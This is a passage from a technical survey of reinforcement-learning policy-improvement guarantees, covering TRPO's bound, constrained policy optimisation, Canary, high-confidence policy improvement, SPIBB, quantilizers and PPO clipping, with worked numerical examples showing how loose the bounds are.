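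Let g(s) now be the expected advantage of π_new's own action in state s. The old policy's expected advantage is zero, so g(s) equals the average difference between the advantages of the two coupled actions. That difference is zero when the policies agree. When they disagree, which happens with probability at most α, it is at most 2ε. Hence

|g(s)| ≤ 2αε

The rest follows the 2002 proof. With probability at least (1−α)ᵗ, the two policies have agreed at every step before time t and are in the same state. Otherwise, the values of g in their two states differ by at most 4αε. This gives

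|E_new[g(sₜ)] − E_old[g(sₜ)]| ≤ 4αε(1 − (1−α)ᵗ)

Summing over time with the discount gives the difference between J and L:

|J(π_new) − L(π_new)| ≤ 4α²γε / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))] ≤ 4α²γε/(1−γ)²

The surrogate's error grows with α² because an error requires the policies to disagree twice, first on an action that leads them to different states and then on the action to take there. The surrogate already accounts correctly for a single disagreement. Schulman and colleagues also derive the same bound without coupling, by treating the new policy as a perturbation of the old one's transition probabilities.

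### Why the return cannot fall

Call the right-hand side of the KL version M(π). At π_old, the divergence is zero and L equals J, so M(π_old) = J(π_old). If the learner chooses π_new to maximise M, then M(π_new) is at least M(π_old), and

J(π_new) ≥ M(π_new) ≥ M(π_old) = J(π_old)

The guarantee of monotonic improvement holds for any new policy with M at least as high as M(π_old), so the learner doesn't need to find the best possible one. It also holds when the learner searches only the policies that a given neural network can represent, because π_old is one of them. After each update, the learner calculates new advantages and constructs a new M around the new policy, so the guarantee applies to every step, though again only for the training reward.

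### How small the guaranteed steps are

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. A surrogate gain of 1 therefore guarantees an improvement only if the largest KL divergence in any state is below 1/39,600, or about 0.000025 nats. No update can achieve that gain with such a small divergence, because Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to 0.0036, which limits g to 0.0071 and the surrogate gain to 0.71. The largest improvement that the KL version can guarantee in one update is about 0.13.

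In the two-state problem, much of this caution comes from using KL. The largest absolute advantage under π_old is 34.5, for switching out of j, so C is about 1.37 million. Under the total variation version of the bound, the best update raises the probability of switching out of i by 0.0012, lowers the probability of switching out of j by the same amount, and guarantees an improvement of 2.0, close to the 2.2 guaranteed by the full 2002 bound. Under the KL version, the best update changes these probabilities by only 0.000024 and guarantees an improvement of 0.04. Switching is rare in both states, so for such a small change in its probability the KL divergence is about 50 times the square of the total variation distance.

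Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, calculate that at γ = 0.99, guaranteed improvement requires the policy to change by less than a quarter of a percentage point in any state. They cite measurements by Engstrom and colleagues in which TRPO kept the average KL divergence near 0.05 nats, and they call this at least 20 times too large. The gap looks wider when both figures are expressed as KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance below 0.0025 only when the KL divergence is below 0.0000125 nats, which is 4,000 times smaller than 0.05.

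### From the theorem to the algorithm

Schulman and colleagues note that the theorem's penalty would make steps very small, and they found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint. It maximises L over the policies whose KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ, which is 0.01 in all of their experiments. This gives up the guarantee of improvement. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the theorem's penalty for a divergence of 0.01 nats is 396, while the surrogate gain is at most 14, so the bound allows a loss of at least 382. But if no advantage is below −1, no policy can lose more than 100, by the performance difference lemma, so the bound is vacuous.

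The constraint should apply in every state, but TRPO applies it to an average over the states that the current policy visits. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, points out that a learner without a model of the environment cannot work out the largest divergence because it does not know all the states. In a large problem, the largest divergence may also be needlessly strict. However, the average gives little protection in states that the current policy seldom visits, such as the earlier example of a state reached once in 10,000 steps. Achiam also derived a bound that uses an average distance. Iwaki and Asada (2017), in *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement*, extended the worst-state theorem to data that include actions from older policies, but also used an average in their experiments.

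The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them from samples, in one of two ways:

- The single-path method runs the current policy and adds up the discounted rewards that follow each action. It needs no control over the environment and can run on a physical robot.
- The vine method returns to selected states along the way, tries several actions from each, and follows each one for a short time with the same random numbers. This makes comparisons between actions much less noisy, but it takes many more simulated steps and requires an environment that the learner can reset to any state.

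In the single-path method, the learner multiplies each action's estimated value by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This estimates L for a new policy without running it, but a few samples can dominate the estimate if the new policy makes a rare action much more likely. Because of sampling error, the estimate can therefore rise when L itself falls. Schulman and colleagues leave estimation error out of their theorem, though they expect Kakade and Langford's treatment of it to apply to their method too.

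Achiam calculated that if every estimated advantage is within c of the truth, the errors add a loss of at most 2c/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance between the old and new policies. With c = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and the largest average distance that a KL limit of 0.01 allows, the bound is 1.4. This bound shrinks in proportion to the distance, so a small step limits the loss from bad estimates as well as from unfamiliar states.

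Achiam's formula requires a limit on the error in every state that matters, including states for which the learner has little data. Sandhu and Parr show that a policy's improvement depends on how accurate the value estimates are in the states that the next policy will visit. They suggest collecting data from those states instead of restricting the update. Their method holds the policy under evaluation fixed while a separate data-gathering policy moves towards the likely next policy. Once the value estimates have settled, it makes the full update. When they applied this method to a successor of TRPO, it matched or improved on the unmodified successor's results in Atari games and simulated control tasks, with much larger policy updates. However, the data-gathering policy still has to change gradually, and the value estimates can be wrong even after they settle.

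Even with good estimates, finding the exact solution to the constrained problem would be too expensive. TRPO approximates L by a straight line with gradient g, now a vector of derivatives with respect to the parameters, and the KL divergence by ½ΔᵀFΔ. The solution is a step along the natural gradient,

Δ = √(2δ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) · F⁻¹g

For a network with 33,500 parameters, F would have more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids storing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds F⁻¹g approximately from products of F with a series of vectors. Ten iterations were enough in practice, and calculating the products on a tenth of the data kept the total computation for them close to that for an ordinary gradient.

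This approximation can violate the KL constraint. For the one-parameter policy with a switching probability of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula raises the probability to 0.040, which gives a KL divergence of 0.017 nats, two-thirds above the limit. The formula also makes the step equally large, in terms of KL, whether the gradient is steep or almost flat, so TRPO attempts a full-sized step even if the estimated gradient is mostly noise. Under the theorem's penalty, a smaller possible gain leads to a smaller step.

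A line search corrects some of these errors. TRPO tries the full step and keeps shortening it until the estimated surrogate rises and the average KL divergence is within δ. In the example, halving the step reduces the divergence to 0.003 nats. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. But the search uses the same samples as the rest of the update, so it doesn't test whether the new policy's true return is higher.

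Each update's limit is measured from the current policy, so small steps can again add up. Even with a limit of 0.01 nats in every state, after 15 updates the limit no longer restricts the total variation distance from the starting policy. The experiments ran for hundreds of updates.

### Simulated robots

Schulman and colleagues trained three simulated robots to move forward: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They rewarded mainly forward speed, with a small penalty for effort, and gave the hopper a bonus for staying upright. The policies were neural networks with between 364 and 8,206 parameters. Each run had 200 updates, with 50,000 simulated steps per update for the swimmer and a million for the other two. A fourth task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, used a linear policy with six parameters.

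Both versions of TRPO solved all four tasks and found the best solutions, averaged over five runs. The natural gradient is the most informative comparison because it used essentially the same update direction, but with a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit. The researchers tried a range of step sizes for it, each three times the last, and kept the best. It did well on the pole and the swimmer but never learned to move the hopper or the walker forward. This is good evidence that limiting the KL divergence of each step helps, even when the limit is far too loose for the theorem to guarantee improvement. Two methods that search without gradients did poorly on the larger problems.

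Schulman and colleagues also tested whether it matters that TRPO limits the average divergence across states instead of the largest. They could do this only on the pole-balancing task, where limiting the largest divergence was manageable. Doing so made learning somewhat slower, and they concluded that the two constraints have similar effects. The evidence for this is thin because the policy had only six parameters. It couldn't change its behaviour drastically in one rare state while leaving it almost unchanged elsewhere, which is much easier for a large network.

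### Atari games

The second set of experiments used seven Atari games, with the screen image as input. Every game used the same network design, with 33,500 parameters, and the same KL limit of 0.01. Training lasted 500 updates, which took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. The table compares the scores with those of random play, an expert human and two earlier methods, deep Q-learning and UCC-I. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the value of each action, and UCC-I trains a network on the results of a planning program that searches ahead through possible moves.

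| Game | Random | Human | Deep Q-learning | UCC-I | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425 | 860 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31.0 | 168 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 741 | 535 | 431 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3.0 | 20.0 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,909 | 788 |
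| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 692 | 568 | 450 |

Single-path TRPO scored higher than deep Q-learning on four games, though only slightly on Q*bert, and far lower on Beam Rider and Breakout. UCC-I had the highest score of the three methods on every game. The vine method used four times as many simulated steps per update as the single-path method but did better only on Breakout and Q*bert. Each version of TRPO had just one run per game, and Schulman and colleagues note that results vary substantially between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. One method with one KL limit learned both robot control and games from images, but the scores don't show how much the limit contributed, because the Atari experiments had no version of TRPO without it.

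## 2015–2019: bounds on safety costs and on doing worse than a trusted baseline

TRPO limits each update so that the estimated return stays roughly accurate, but a policy can earn a higher return while doing more damage. Several methods from 2015 to 2019 therefore offer guarantees about harm. Constrained policy optimisation limits a cost that the designers specify. High-confidence policy improvement and baseline bootstrapping limit the chance that a new policy does worse than the one already in use. Quantilizers limit harms that the designers have not specified.

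### A limit on expected cost

Achiam and colleagues give the learner a cost signal as well as a reward. A robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe area. J_C(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, discounted in the same way as the return, and the designers set a limit d on it. The learner looks for the policy with the highest return among those with J_C(π) ≤ d.

To predict a new policy's cost before running it, the learner can use the same kind of surrogate as for the return. Let g(s) be the new policy's expected cost advantage in state s, which is the cost its choice there adds relative to the old policy's behaviour. The surrogate averages g over the old policy's states instead of the new policy's, so its error is

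(1/(1−γ)) Σₛ (d_new(s) − d_old(s)) g(s)

where d_new and d_old are the two state distributions. Let ε be the largest value of |g(s)| in any state. The sum is then at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the state distributions. That distance is at most γ/(1−γ) times the average distance between the action distributions, which gives a bound in both directions:

|J_C(new) − J_C(old) − (1/(1−γ)) E_old[g(s)]| ≤ (2γε/(1−γ)²) · E_old[TV(new, old in s)]

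The same inequality holds for the return, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages. It replaces the worst-state distance in TRPO's theorem with the average distance over visited states, but ε is still a maximum over all states.

In the two-state problem, suppose each step spent in j costs 1. The old policy has an expected cost of 33.2. Raising the probability of switching out of i from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the expected cost by 16.7. The surrogate predicts an increase of 22.2 and the bound on its error is 43.9, so the theorem places the change between −21.7 and 66.1. The learner starts in i, so its total cost cannot exceed 99, and no policy could add more than 65.8. The upper bound of 66.1 is therefore vacuous, even though the switching probability rose by only one percentage point.

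### The violation that the theorem allows

One way to use the inequality is to add the error bound to the estimated cost and require the sum to stay below d. Achiam and colleagues describe such an update, which would also guarantee that the return never falls, but they expect its steps to be too small when γ is close to 1. Their practical algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), omits the error term and relies on a trust region. Each update maximises the estimated return subject to two conditions:

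J_C(old) + (1/(1−γ)) E_old[g(s)] ≤ d

E_old[KL(new‖old in s)] ≤ δ

The estimated cost is then within the limit, but the true cost can exceed it by as much as the surrogate's error. By Pinsker's inequality and the concavity of the square root, the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2). Substituting this into the bound gives

J_C(new) ≤ d + (2γε/(1−γ)²) · √(δ/2) = d + √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted violation is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is vacuous. Reducing the permitted violation to 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005 nats. The formula also limits how much return a trust-region update can lose, and that limit is just as loose.

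The permitted violation does not accumulate over updates. CPO estimates the current policy's cost at each update and compares it with the same limit d, so the bound has the same form after the hundredth update as after the first, however far the policy has moved. The bound holds only if some policy in the trust region meets the estimated cost limit. If none does, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward. Like TRPO's theorem, the derivation assumes exact advantages.

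### Costs in the robot experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the circle task, the robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but incurred a cost for each step outside a strip much narrower than the circle. In the gather task, which they ran with the point mass and the ant, the robot earned a reward of 10 for each apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, and assuming ε = 1, the theorem allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to about 5,600.

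In practice, CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, and almost exactly to the limit for the point mass. TRPO, which ignored the costs, exceeded the limits, so the constraints did restrict what the robots could do.

The main comparison was with a primal-dual method, which raises a penalty on cost while the cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. This method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In the ant's circle task, the cost rose sharply when the robot learned to run, at around update 350, because the penalty did not rise fast enough. Fixed penalties were hard to set. On the same task, a coefficient of 1 led to very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

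These results are partly due to a safety margin. In all tasks but one, CPO constrained a padded cost, which was the true cost plus a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps. Most of the published curves show this padded cost. In a separate comparison of the true cost, padding almost completely made up for the algorithm's approximation errors, and CPO nearly met the limit without it. The curves are averages over five or ten runs, so single runs may have exceeded the limit by more.

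### From average cost to the chance of a high cost

A limit of 10 on expected cost permits a policy that costs nothing in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that the cost of a run exceeds d. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which requires only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. When μ is below d,

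P(cost ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d−μ)²)

The mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit to guarantee at most a 2% probability of exceeding it. Canary uses surrogates to estimate the mean and the mean square of the cost, and otherwise updates the policy much as CPO does.

Its worst-case bound contains the same factor, √(2δ)γ/(1−γ)², where γ is now the discount on costs. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the bound loosens without limit as this discount approaches 1. In their experiments they set the discount to 1, which makes the bound infinite, so the theorem provides no guarantee for their results.

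The comparison used 30 training runs per method on each of three tasks: an ant with a limited battery, a robot that had to reach a target while avoiding hazards, and a small grid with icy tiles. The table gives averages over the second half of training. For this comparison, CPO used a cost of 1 for any run that exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise.

| | Ant with battery | Hazard avoidance | Icy grid |
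|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding the limit, Canary | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Chance of exceeding the limit, CPO | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Runs that met the 2% target, Canary | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Runs that met the 2% target, CPO | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Reward, Canary | 81 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Reward, CPO | 203 | 12.1 | 0.96 |

Canary was safer but earned much less reward. On the hazard task, a method that constrains the average cost of the worst runs met the target equally often and earned a higher average reward of 6.4.

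Canary's safety on the first two tasks came largely from the looseness of Cantelli's inequality. No run on either task satisfied the seven-deviation condition, and the median gaps were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations. Most runs still met the 2% target because the inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of costs. Assuming normally distributed costs would have been far too optimistic, since for the ant it implies a violation probability about two million times lower than Tangri and Calliess observed.

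### Testing a new policy on recorded data

CPO has to run each new policy to measure its safety cost, which is not always acceptable. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where it can take years to find out how well a policy works. In such cases the learner may have only data recorded from an existing policy, the baseline, and the designers want assurance that a replacement will not be worse.

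*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm for which the user chooses a minimum return and a failure probability p. The algorithm either proposes a new policy or reports that it has found none, and the probability that it proposes a policy with a return below the minimum is at most p. In the experiments, the minimum was an estimate of the baseline's own return and p was 5%.

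To estimate a new policy's return from the baseline's runs, the algorithm multiplies the return of each run by a weight:

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ)/π_base(aₜ|sₜ)

Each run's return is weighted by the run's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the baseline. If the baseline has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take, the average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. Otherwise, the estimate tends to be too low, which is safer than too high.

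The weights can be extreme. If the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability for ten steps and the new policy always takes the first, only one recorded run in 1,024 is consistent with the new policy on average, and it has a weight of 1,024. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data these methods require can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

To deal with such weights, Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and cap each weighted return at a value c. The cap can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true return. For n runs, with m and v as the mean and variance of the capped values, the bound is

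m − √(2v·ln(2/p)/n) − 7c·ln(2/p)/(3(n−1))

With n = 1,000, p = 0.05, m = 0.6, v = 1 and c = 10, each deduction is about 0.086, so the data support a return of at least 0.43, compared with the estimate of 0.6. Thomas and colleagues use a small part of the data to choose c. They also tried two tighter bounds, one from Student's t-test and one from bootstrap resampling. They call these "semi-safe" because the approximations behind them hold only with enough data.

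If the algorithm tested many policies on the same data, one might pass by chance. It therefore uses a fifth of the runs to find a single candidate and tests that candidate once on the rest. When data are scarce, the search mixes the candidate with the initial policy, as in conservative policy iteration, and uses cross-validation to choose the weight. At a weight of 0.5, an action with an initial probability of 0.4 can have any probability from 0.2 to 0.7 in the mixed policy. This limit helps the search avoid candidates that merely fit noise in the training data, but the guarantee comes from the test on unseen runs.

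On the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the method with the strict bound found an improvement with 900 recorded runs, or 400 when it used the mixture. With the bootstrap, 50 runs could be enough. By comparison, Thomas and colleagues report that on their gridworld, conservative policy iteration would need more runs than their plots covered, about 1,400, to change the policy even once.

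They also tested repeated updates, including on a task built from a large company's online advertising data. The methods made no errors on the gridworld or advertising task and wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the car task, well below the permitted 5%.

The failure probability p applies to each proposal separately. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2p, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kp. At p = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. The version of the repeated algorithm that Thomas and colleagues recommend also reuses old test data to make the tests more powerful. Its strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy, because after that the test data have influenced which policies the algorithm tests.

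### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues constrain the search for a new policy instead of adding a test at the end. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), counts how often each action occurs in each state in the recorded data. If an action has fewer than N examples in a state, the new policy must give it the same probability as the baseline does. The new policy can redistribute the remaining probability freely among the actions with at least N examples.

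Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third has fewer than N examples. The new policy keeps the third at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to whichever of the first two looks better. The permitted change therefore depends on how many examples each action has, which a KL limit averaged over states doesn't take into account.

To decide which actions look better, SPIBB estimates the environment's transition probabilities and rewards from the data and finds the best permitted policy in that estimated model. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, V the largest possible absolute return, and Ĵ a policy's return in the estimated model. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1−p,

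J(π_new) ≥ J(π_base) − ζ

ζ = (4V/(1−γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2SA·2^S/p)) − (Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_base))

The first term of ζ allows for errors in the estimated model. The second subtracts the improvement that the model predicts, so the theorem guarantees a real improvement only if the predicted improvement exceeds this allowance.

This bound is very loose in the main experiment, which used a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.95. The agent moved in the chosen direction 75% of the time and in another direction otherwise. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. With N = 20, one of the values tested, and p = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require an N of about 33 million.

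SPIBB nevertheless worked well. Laroche and colleagues repeated the procedure 100,000 times, with new data each time, and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%. An ordinary method, which chose the best policy in the estimated model, improved on the baseline on average but fairly often learned a disastrous policy, sometimes even with large data sets. The baseline rarely took some actions, so the data contained only one or two examples of them. If a rare action had once led towards the goal by luck, the estimated model predicted that it always would.

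SPIBB could not exploit such accidents. Even in its worst 1% of runs, it did at least as well as the baseline, except when N was low and the dataset held only ten trajectories. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly as safe but remained further from the optimum.

A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy take actions that are rare in the data less often than the baseline does, but never more often. The variant has no safety theorem, yet it was safer and performed better on this task. It probably benefited from the baseline's usual actions being better than average, since its advantage disappeared when a random policy collected the data.

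On randomly generated problems with 50 states, the ordinary method did better than SPIBB on small data sets when the baseline was poor, because almost any change was an improvement. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1% of runs.

Laroche and colleagues also trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Positions in this task never repeat exactly, so the researchers replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained. The network did worse than the baseline on average without the restriction. It beat the baseline on average when the restriction was applied with any N of at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs when N was at least 8. The theorem does not cover this version, and the measure of similarity suited this particular task.

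### Quantilizers

The methods so far depend on a specified cost or reward. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed quantilizers for cases where the specification leaves out something important. Her abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that maximises its stock market winnings whether or not this causes a crash.

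A quantilizer ranks the available actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the total probability under a reference policy π_ref. It then samples one of these in proportion to its probability under π_ref. With q = 0.01, it acts as π_ref does in the best 1% of cases, as judged by the proxy. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to π_ref.

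Every action above the cut-off becomes 1/q times as likely as under π_ref, actions at the cut-off become at most that much more likely, and all others have probability zero. Hence π_q(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the cost of an action and is never negative, then

E_q[c] = Σₐ π_q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ π_ref(a)c(a) = (1/q) E_ref[c]

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. Neither the quantilizer nor the proof depends on c, so the bound holds for every non-negative cost. The bound is exact if all the harmful actions lie in the top fraction q. No other policy with the same limit on the probability ratio has a higher expected proxy reward, because the quantilizer gives the actions with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the limit allows.

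Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million, and the disaster costs a million units. The policy's expected cost is then 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes the disaster with probability at most one in 10,000, so its expected cost is at most 100. If the proxy rewards of the reference policy's actions follow a normal distribution, the benefits and the bounds for different values of q are as follows.

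| q | Average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference | Largest possible increase in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Each tenfold increase in the possible cost yields a smaller gain in proxy reward. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. But a KL limit of 4.6 nats would not by itself cap how many times more likely a rare, harmful action could become.

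The proof fails if costs can be negative. Suppose the reference policy's harms and benefits cancel out, so its average cost is zero. The formula would then give an upper bound of zero on the average cost, even though the top fraction q might contain only harmful actions.

### How the factor compounds

If a quantilizer makes a thousand unrelated decisions, its total expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. This bound may no longer hold when earlier actions affect later ones. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a rule that allows each action to be up to 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy allows a sequence of T actions to be up to (1/q)^T times as likely.

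Suppose the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and harm occurs only if it takes the first action ten times in a row. Harm then has a probability of one in 1,024. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks the first action higher at every step takes it every time, so harm is certain. The bound on the cost is therefore exact in this case.

Even if the quantilizer discards little at each step, its bound becomes weak over a long sequence. With q = 0.9, it discards only the worst tenth of the reference policy's probability at each step, but the factor reaches about 38,000 after 100 steps. To keep the factor below 100 over 1,000 steps, q must be at least 0.9954, so the quantilizer can discard less than half a percent at each step.

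The designer can avoid this by ranking complete plans instead of single steps. The factor is then 1/q for the whole plan, however long it is. But if the quantilizer draws plans from the reference policy until one passes the cut-off, it needs an average of 1/q draws and has to predict the proxy reward of each plan.

The factor also compounds if each quantilized policy becomes the reference for the next round of training. With q = 0.5, 20 rounds allow the cost to rise by a factor of about a million, whereas the factor would remain 2 with a fixed reference.

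### What the designers have to know

In the two-state problem with the mistaken reward, the designers value only staying in i. If they added a cost for time spent in j, CPO could prevent the learner from moving there. But they would have to know that time in j is harmful, and if they knew that, they could also correct the reward.

High-confidence policy improvement and SPIBB do not need a cost function, but they need recorded data, the baseline's action probabilities and a correct reward. With enough data, both would accept a policy that moves to j at once and stays there, and further data would only increase the confidence of that decision. The policy's measured return is 198, compared with 131.9 for the baseline, but its true return is zero, compared with the baseline's 66.1.

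A quantilizer gives some protection here even if nobody notices the mistake. If the baseline is the reference policy and each step that does not earn the true reward counts as a cost of 1, the reference policy's expected cost is 33.9. A quantilizer that ranks complete plans with q = 0.5 then has an expected cost of at most 67.8, so its expected true return is at least 32.2. The reference policy's cost is already high enough that stronger selection, with q below about 0.34, pushes the bound above the maximum possible cost of 100, where it guarantees nothing.

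The guarantee thus depends on how safe the reference policy is on average, which is hard to establish for rare harms. If 10,000 independently recorded actions include no disaster, the data show with 95% confidence only that the probability of a disaster is below about 0.03% per action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply that probability by up to 100, so its own probability of disaster could be as high as 3%. To show with the same confidence that the quantilizer's probability is below one in 10,000, the designers would need about three million recorded actions without a disaster.

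## From 2017: proximal policy optimisation replaces the constraint with clipping

TRPO worked on both robots and Atari games, but its update was complicated. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried to match TRPO's reliability using ordinary gradient steps. Their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), replaces the KL constraint with a clipped objective, so that the learner gains little or nothing by moving an action's probability too far. PPO became one of the most widely used algorithms in reinforcement learning, but later measurements cast doubt on whether clipping is what keeps its updates small.

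### The cost of TRPO's step

To respect a KL limit, TRPO must estimate how fast the divergence grows as the parameters change. This requires second derivatives, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at π_old. TRPO runs the conjugate gradient method and a line search for each step, and takes only one step per batch of experience. The batches must also be large, as Sun, Ellis and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*.

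Schulman and colleagues add that TRPO is incompatible with some common network designs, including those that use dropout or share parameters between the policy and the value function. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same parameters give different probabilities on each pass. When parameters are shared, a step can also change the value estimates, and TRPO's constraint doesn't limit that change because it covers only the policy's outputs.

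PPO collects a batch of experience, estimates the advantages, and makes several passes over the batch, taking a small gradient step on each minibatch. With 2,048 time steps per batch, minibatches of 64 and ten passes, for example, it takes 320 steps before collecting new data. Repeated passes make better use of the data, but after the first step the policy being trained is no longer the one that collected them. Without a limit, repeated steps on the surrogate objective can change the policy drastically.

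### The clipped objective

Let ρ be the probability ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) for an action in the batch, and A its estimated advantage. The surrogate objective averages ρA. PPO instead averages

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Here ε is the distance from 1 to either end of the range, not the largest advantage as in the earlier theorems. The cases below use ε = 0.2, the value that did best in the paper.

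| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | ρA: the gradient raises the ratio | ρA: the gradient raises the ratio | 1.2A: no gradient |
| Negative advantage | 0.8A: no gradient | ρA: the gradient lowers the ratio | ρA: the gradient lowers the ratio |

Inside the range, PPO's objective is the same as the surrogate. Outside it, the gradient depends on whether the ratio has moved in the direction that increases the surrogate. If a good action is already more than 1.2 times as likely as before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. But if a good action has become much less likely, perhaps because of a step that favoured other actions, the full gradient remains and raises its probability again. The reverse holds for bad actions.

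Taking the minimum preserves this corrective gradient. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum and found that the method performed extremely badly.

The clipped objective is never higher than the surrogate, so Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound. However, it is not a lower bound on the true return. Inside the clipping range the two objectives are equal, so the clipped objective has the same error as the surrogate from the change in state distribution. TRPO's theorem subtracts a penalty to account for this error.

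### Why ratios leave the range

Once an action's ratio is clipped, its own samples stop contributing to the gradient, but samples of other actions can still move its probability further from its old value. In state i of the two-state problem, π_old switches with probability 0.01. Switching has an advantage of 31.6 and staying has one of −0.32. When the switching probability reaches 0.012, its ratio is 1.2 and the switching samples no longer contribute. But the ratio for staying is still 0.998, so the staying samples continue to raise the probability of switching. The objective keeps rising, at a hundredth of its original slope, until the switching probability reaches 0.208, almost 21 times its original value. Beyond that the objective is flat, with the same value at 0.208 as at 1.

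In state j, staying is the better action and already has a probability of 0.99, so its ratio can't exceed 1.01 and clipping never affects it. The objective is highest when the policy never switches out of j, which makes KL(old‖new) infinite.

In a neural network, samples from different states also affect one another because they share parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that a small step along the overall gradient pushes a clipped ratio further out whenever that step would have improved the sample's unclipped term. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, although the clipping range ended at 1.2. Optimisers with momentum can also push a ratio further out, because they carry over gradients from before it left the range.

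Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that the policy can step arbitrarily far outside the region where the objective has a gradient, and that nothing then pulls it back.

If every action's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance in each state would be at most 0.1 and KL(old‖new) at most 0.22 nats. Even these bounds would be far too loose for TRPO's theorem to guarantee an improvement at γ = 0.99. But the objective includes only the actions in the batch. Wang and colleagues show that, with three or more actions, the sampled action's ratio can stay in this range while the new policy gives another action zero probability, which makes KL(old‖new) infinite.

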